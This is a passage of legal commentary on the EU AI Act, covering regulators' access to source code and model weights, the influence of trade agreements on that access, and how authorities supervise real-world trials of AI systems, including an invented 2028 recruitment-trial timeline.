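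The newer rules for general-purpose AI models treat source code and model weights separately. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate such models using "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lists access to source code and to model weights as different items. It also includes access to the hosting infrastructure and lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging that would track the Commission's access. The draft already named weights, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules entered into force on 10 August 2026.

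The Commission cannot settle the meaning of Article 74(13) through rules made under a different article. Article 92 is also wider, because it allows "means and tools" including source code, while Article 74(13) mentions only source code. Even so, the separate listing of source code and weights makes it harder to argue that "source code" in the Act already includes weights.

Weights therefore probably fall outside Article 74(13), but this may not help providers. Under Article 14(4)(a) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, an authority can demand relevant "data or information on compliance and technical aspects of the product", which describes weights quite well. If weights are not source code, the authority would have to meet only the general requirements of relevance and proportionality, not the two special conditions. A provider that wanted the protection of those conditions would have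 to argue that its weights are source code.

In the recruitment case, the authority would probably have to get the weights from the model's maker, but Article 75(3) does not expressly entitle it to a copy of the model.

### The "embedded software" route

Article 14(4)(a) also covers "access to embedded software" where an authority needs it to assess compliance. It does not require the authority to try other methods first. If the phrase included the source code of high-risk AI systems, authorities would have little reason to use Article 74(13).

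Article 74(13) probably overrides the general powers in the Market Surveillance Regulation where the two overlap. Under Article 2(1) of that regulation, more specific provisions with the same objective take precedence. Article 74(13) allows access "only when" both conditions hold, and those conditions would mean little if an authority could avoid them by citing another article. The legislators also stated that the rules on data sets and remote inspections apply "without prejudice" to the general powers, but included no such wording in the paragraph on source code.

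Recital 156 of the AI Act supports the opposite view, because it says authorities should have all the enforcement powers in both regulations. But a recital cannot override the word "only" in Article 74(13). The two are also compatible if the general power still applies wherever Article 74(13) does not.

The general power still applies in many cases. An authority might examine the compiled program inside a medical device without asking for the source code. Article 74(5) also expressly preserves its power to buy a sample and reverse-engineer it. Article 74(13) covers only high-risk systems, and it does not govern investigations under the Article 5 bans.

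This has the odd result that an authority investigating a banned use might be able to demand software without meeting the two conditions, while one checking a recruitment tool would have to meet them. A provider could object that "embedded software" means software built into a device, which would exclude a hosted chatbot. The authority could rely instead on the broader words "technical specifications, data or information", but a court might hesitate to read a right to source code into them when the legislators regulated access to source code separately.

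### How trade policy shaped the wording

Governments use source-code clauses in trade agreements to stop each other from forcing foreign companies to reveal their source code. Article 207 of the EU-UK trade agreement, reproduced in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, prohibits either side from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, the source code" of software owned by the other side's companies. The article makes exceptions for courts and competition authorities, among others. A regulator may also require access under laws on "public safety with regard to users online", with safeguards against disclosure.

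That last exception fits some AI investigations better than others. If a British company made the recruitment tool, the UK could argue that bias against job applicants does not concern the safety of online users. The EU might then have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, warned of such conflicts before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Her study concluded that the EU's position on source code in trade talks limited its ability to regulate AI in consumers' interests (University of Amsterdam, *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation*, 2021). She was especially concerned about talks at the World Trade Organization. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2021), asked the EU to restrict the source code clauses to forced technology transfers or to exempt measures on algorithmic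 accountability.

Irion later obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request, as Euractiv reported in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*. In a note of 9 April 2021, the Commission's trade department asked colleagues drafting the Act to delete the word "full" from the wording on market surveillance authorities' access to source code. It also wanted those who saw the code to have a duty of confidentiality. According to the passages quoted by Most Favoured Nation, all the requested changes appeared in the proposal the Commission published later that month. The first change remains in Article 74, which gives authorities "full access" to data sets but only "access" to source code.

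The Commission was fairly open about the link to trade policy. In *Proposal for AI Act*, a Commission presentation to a Council working party, Gross (2021) described the conditions as "in line with ongoing international negotiations related to source code protection". But the April note does not explain the strictest part of the present test, the requirement to try other methods first. That requirement was not in the Commission's proposal and appeared in the Council's text a year later. Trade policy helps to explain why access is narrow, but there is less evidence that it made access a last resort.

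More documents might show whether it did. In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked for the trade department's correspondence about the Act from April 2021 onwards. The Commission identified 14 documents and at first released three in full, according to the European Ombudsman.

The EU continues to agree to such clauses, including with Singapore and India. EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* argues that the exceptions in the Singapore agreement depend on trade-law proportionality tests and could make oversight "difficult or even impossible". This seems too pessimistic about Article 74(13), since an authority that meets its conditions has already given reasons, shown necessity and tried less intrusive methods.

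The greater risk is that trade commitments could make it hard to relax those conditions later. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) says nobody yet knows what effective audits of complex AI will look like or how much developers will have to disclose. It therefore warns against consolidating approaches that could restrict effective regulation. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*, the Parliament has asked for trade agreements to preserve the "technical access needed by regulators to enforce the AI Act".

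### Trade secrets and public findings

Companies have good reasons to want limits on access, because source code can contain years of work and a court that later rules a request unlawful cannot undo a leak. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite a report that large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, raised concerns about trade secrets while legislators were drafting the Act.

Regulators need some evidence that the provider has not selected or prepared for them. The provider writes the documentation, assembles the testing data and decides much of what the system logs. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite Busuioc and colleagues, who see direct access to data and code as a form of transparency that is harder to manipulate. The argument for direct access is strongest where the provider's own code contains filters, thresholds or settings that affect the result. It is weaker where a large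 model determines most of the result, and an authority can often get independent evidence by testing the system through its own account.

The Act tries to reconcile these interests through confidentiality. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity and must delete the data once they no longer need it. Article 74(14) repeats that Article 78 covers any information market surveillance authorities obtain. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou doubt that the repetition adds anything legally and suggest legislators may have wanted to reassure companies.

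Busuioc and colleagues feared that these duties would keep information about AI systems from the public, making it harder for civil society to act. But Article 17 of the Market Surveillance Regulation also requires authorities to work with "a high level of transparency" and publish information they consider relevant to protecting end users, while respecting commercial secrecy. An authority could announce that the recruitment tool disadvantages women, and explain the fault in general terms, without publishing any code.

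However, the regulation defines an end user as someone to whom a product has been made available. In the recruitment case, that is the employer. So Article 17 does not clearly require the authority to publish what the rejected applicant would need to know, even though the investigation began with the applicant's complaint.

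## How authorities supervise tests in real-world conditions

Market surveillance normally begins once a product is on the market. For AI this can be too late, because developers often have to try a system on real people to learn how it behaves. A job applicant can miss out on an interview if the prototype is faulty. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system's launch, but not testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 76, market surveillance authorities supervise these tests.

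A test in real-world conditions is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system complies with the Act, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, as long as it fulfils all the conditions in Article 57 or 60. If a provider breaks one of these conditions, the authority could treat the trial as the launch of a non-compliant system. Calling the product a "beta" does not prevent this. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that even supplying a system for free, or using it for the company's own purposes, can count as a launch.

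### Planning, approval and registration

Under Article 60, a provider may test a high-risk system at any time before its launch, alone or with organisations that plan to use it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current conditions. The provider first writes a plan describing the test's objectives and method, the places, people and period it covers, and how the provider will monitor it. The provider then submits the plan to the market surveillance authority of the state where it wants to run the test. The Article 5 bans still apply, as does any ethical review that other laws require.

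The authority has 30 days to answer. If it does not, both the trial and the plan count as approved, except in states whose law does not provide for tacit approval, where the provider must wait for an authorisation. Article 60 does not specify whether a request for more information counts as an answer, so a provider that received such a request and started on day 31 would be taking a risk. If the authority objects to the plan, it must give its grounds and explain how the provider can challenge the objection. Trials in several states have no lead authority, so the provider apparently needs approval in each.

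Article 60 also does not fully reflect the AI Office's new role. If a company builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office has the powers in Article 76 and could suspend a trial of the tool. But Article 60, which is in a different chapter, still requires the company to submit its testing plan to a national authority. The company would be wise to consult both authorities before starting.

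The Commission must specify the detailed elements of testing plans in an implementing act, but it does not appear to have adopted one yet. It has drafted an act on regulatory sandboxes, which are test programmes run by authorities. The comments of the European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2026), confirm that this draft is based on Article 58(1). The power to regulate testing plans is in Article 60(1). Until the Commission uses that power, authorities have little more than the Act's definition of a testing plan to work from and may ask for different things.

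Before the trial begins, the provider registers it under an identification number that is unique across the EU. Annex IX of the Act also requires the entry to include contact details for the provider and the deployers involved, a brief description of the system, a summary of the trial plan, and information on any suspension or termination. Providers of police, migration and border systems use a secure, non-public section of the EU database, and those testing AI in critical infrastructure register nationally. Under Article 71(4), only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see most other entries, unless the provider agrees to publication. This makes it hard for outsiders to find out which trials authorities have approved.

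For now, providers of Annex III systems have little reason to use this procedure. Article 60 has applied since August 2026, but until December 2027 a company can put a recruitment tool straight on the market without meeting the high-risk requirements.

### Conditions during the trial

A trial may last only as long as its objectives require, and no more than six months. The provider can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why the extension is needed. The extension requires only notification, so an authority that objects would have to show that the trial has already lasted longer than necessary, or find another ground for intervening.

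Participants, whom the Act calls "subjects", must give informed consent before they take part. Article 61 requires the provider to tell them about:

- the nature and aims of the trial, and any inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions of the trial and how long they are likely to take part
- their right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage
- how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded
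- the trial's identification number and a contact for further information

The provider must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. A participant who withdraws can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but withdrawal does not affect what the testers have already done.

Consent must also be "freely-given", which is difficult to ensure when the tester has power over the participant. A job applicant may suspect that refusing will count against them. An employer could reduce that pressure by making sure the recruiters who make the hiring decision don't know who refused.

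Law enforcement authorities may test a system without participants' consent if asking for it would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the participants, and the testers must delete the participants' personal data afterwards. Read literally, the ban on negative effects would stop the police from arresting someone because of a match the system made during the test. People who do not know about a test cannot withdraw from it or report a problem, and the public cannot see its register entry, so participants depend heavily on the authority's supervision.

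The provider must "appropriately" protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but the Act does not specify how. The provider and the deployers must oversee the trial through qualified staff with the capacity, training and authority to do so. The provider must give deployers the information they need to decide whether to join, and agree with them how to divide responsibilities. It must have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU, and may transfer trial data outside the EU only with appropriate safeguards.

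Finally, it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. In a recruitment trial, an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant while the job is open, but this is much harder once someone else has started work. A good plan would therefore delay final decisions until a person has checked the system's results.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that the Act's rules on experiments also determine "who bears technological uncertainty". Article 60(9) places the burden of financial loss on the provider, which is liable under EU and national law for damage caused during the trial. But an injured participant still has to prove a claim under those laws.

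### When the authority intervenes

Article 60(6) requires member states to give their authorities the power to demand information from the provider, carry out unannounced inspections on site or remotely, and check how the test is run. These powers resemble the general inspection powers, but authorities can use them before a system is launched.

Article 76(3) also lets the authority suspend or terminate the trial, or require the provider and deployer to modify any aspect of it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 76*. The authority can do so if the provider or any third party has informed it of a serious incident, or if it has other grounds to believe that the trial does not meet the conditions in Articles 60 and 61. A participant's complaint could therefore be enough to start the process.

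A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The term also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which could include unlawful discrimination by a recruitment tool.

If no serious incident has occurred and the provider seems to have followed the rules, Article 76(3) does not let an authority stop a trial simply because it considers the trial unwise. But some of the conditions for testing are broad, and a worried authority could argue, for example, that the trial has too few staff to oversee the system effectively.

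The provider must report a serious incident to the authority and take immediate measures to limit the harm. If it cannot limit the harm, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends this way. The AI Act defines recall to include disabling a system, so this duty can apply to hosted software too. The provider must notify the authority of any suspension or termination and of the test's final outcomes.

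When an authority suspends, terminates or modifies a trial, it must give its grounds and explain how the provider can challenge the decision. The decision applies only in the authority's own territory. The authority must share its grounds with the authorities in other states where the provider has tested the system under the plan, but they do not have to take the same measure. Article 76 also does not create a presumption of non-compliance in those states, whereas the Market Surveillance Regulation does for products already on the market.

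### An invented timeline

Suppose a company wants to test a new recruitment tool in 2028 with two employers in different member states. Both employers agree to have a recruiter review every rejection.

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 March | The company submits its plan to the authorities in both states. |
| 3 April | Both authorities approve it, two days before the 30-day period ends. |
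| 10 April | The company has registered the trial and obtained the applicants' consent, and the trial begins. |
| 17 May (week six) | An applicant with a disability complains. The company finds that the tool gives low scores to people with long absences for illness, and that the first employer rejected 11 of them without any human review. |
| 18 May | The company reports a serious incident to the first state's authority and sends the employer a reminder of the rules. |
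| 19 May | The authority considers the reminder inadequate and suspends the trial on its territory. It explains its reasons and how to appeal, and informs the second state's authority. |
| 12 June | After hearing the company, the authority orders changes. Recruiters must assess each application before they see its score, the tool must ignore absences for illness, and the employer must reconsider the 11 applicants. |
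| 26 June | The authority checks the changes in a remote inspection and lifts the suspension. The trial restarts. |
| 10 October | The six-month limit expires, unless the company has notified an extension. |

The company reported the incident well within the deadline. Article 73 generally allows up to 15 days after a provider becomes aware of a serious incident, with shorter periods for deaths and some other cases. The authority suspended the trial before hearing the company, as Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation allows in urgent cases.

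Article 76(3) lets the authority take "either" of two decisions, to suspend or terminate the trial or to require modifications. The authority should still be able to do one after the other, because a suspension would be of little use if it could not then require the provider to fix the problem. The Act sets no procedure for lifting a suspension, so the authority should state in its decision what the company must do before it can restart. The Act also does not pause the six-month testing period during a suspension. The company lost more than five weeks in the first state and may need the extension to collect enough data.

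The second authority could let its trial continue, for example if the employer there had reviewed every rejection. But it would now know about the scoring fault and have good reason to inspect.

### Trials inside a sandbox

A provider can also run a real-world test inside an AI regulatory sandbox, and sandboxes are not limited to high-risk systems. Since the Omnibus, the provider and the authority include the testing plan in the sandbox plan they agree on, and the authority must agree on specific safeguards with the participating companies.

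Under Article 76(2), market surveillance authorities check compliance with Article 60 as part of their supervision of the sandbox. They may allow exceptions to the time limit and the protection of vulnerable participants, but not to the consent and reversibility conditions. The first exception makes sense because an authority that follows a project closely has less need for a fixed end date. The second is more surprising, but it probably lets authorities replace the general condition with safeguards designed for the project, since Article 58(4) still requires authorities to protect fundamental rights, health and safety.

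Companies in a sandbox remain liable for damage to third parties, but authorities cannot fine them for breaches of the AI Act if they follow the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. If a significant risk emerges and cannot be mitigated effectively, the authority can suspend the testing temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office if it does.

Each member state must have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. The Commission accepted feedback on its draft common rules for sandboxes until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*, but does not appear to have adopted them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that authorities may have uneven resources and that providers might choose less stringent sandboxes. Providers would have more reason to do so if some authorities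 granted the exceptions in Article 76(2) more readily than others.

### Trials of medical devices, vehicles and machinery

Until July 2026, Article 60 covered only the uses listed in Annex III. The Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. EU and national rules on testing those products still apply, so a provider may have to satisfy them as well as Article 60.

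For products under Section B, such as vehicles and now machinery, the new Article 60a lets each state decide whether to allow trials. A state that allows them must adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the European Commission before implementing it. The provider and the authority must agree on the testing plan, so silence does not count as approval. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, it expected wider testing to benefit the car industry in particular.

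Article 60a, as adopted, omits the reversibility condition. It requires state frameworks to include points (d) to (j) of Article 60(4), but reversibility is in point (k). The omission may be deliberate, because nobody can reverse an emergency stop or a collision. But a human driver can often override a system before it causes harm, and recital 27, which explains Article 60a, gives no reason for the omission. A state could include the condition in its own framework, which must in any case ensure a high level of protection.

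The omission also causes a problem with consent. Point (i) requires consent under Article 61, so the provider must tell participants how to request the reversal of an output. It must also give them the trial's identification number, although Article 60a leaves out the registration condition in point (c). The consent requirement is also hard to apply to bystanders, because a "subject" is a person who participates in the test. A passenger in a test car clearly participates, but it is doubtful whether a pedestrian crossing in front of it does, and a company could hardly obtain consent from everyone on the street.

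The second drafting problem casts doubt on the authority's power to stop these trials. The Omnibus extended Article 76 to trials under Article 60a and gave the market surveillance authority's role in them to the competent authority for the product. But Article 2(2), which the Omnibus also amended, provides that, apart from some of the sandbox rules, "only" Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI related to Section B products. Article 76 is not on that list, so Article 2(2), read literally, would leave the amendment to Article 76 without effect.

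The better reading is that Article 76 applies to these trials. The legislators adopted both changes in the same regulation, and the sentence they added to Article 76 has no purpose other than covering these trials. The powers to demand information and carry out inspections are less open to challenge, because Article 60a incorporates them from Article 60(6). A company could still challenge a suspension based on the wording of Article 2(2). States can prevent that dispute by writing the powers to suspend, terminate and modify trials into their own frameworks.
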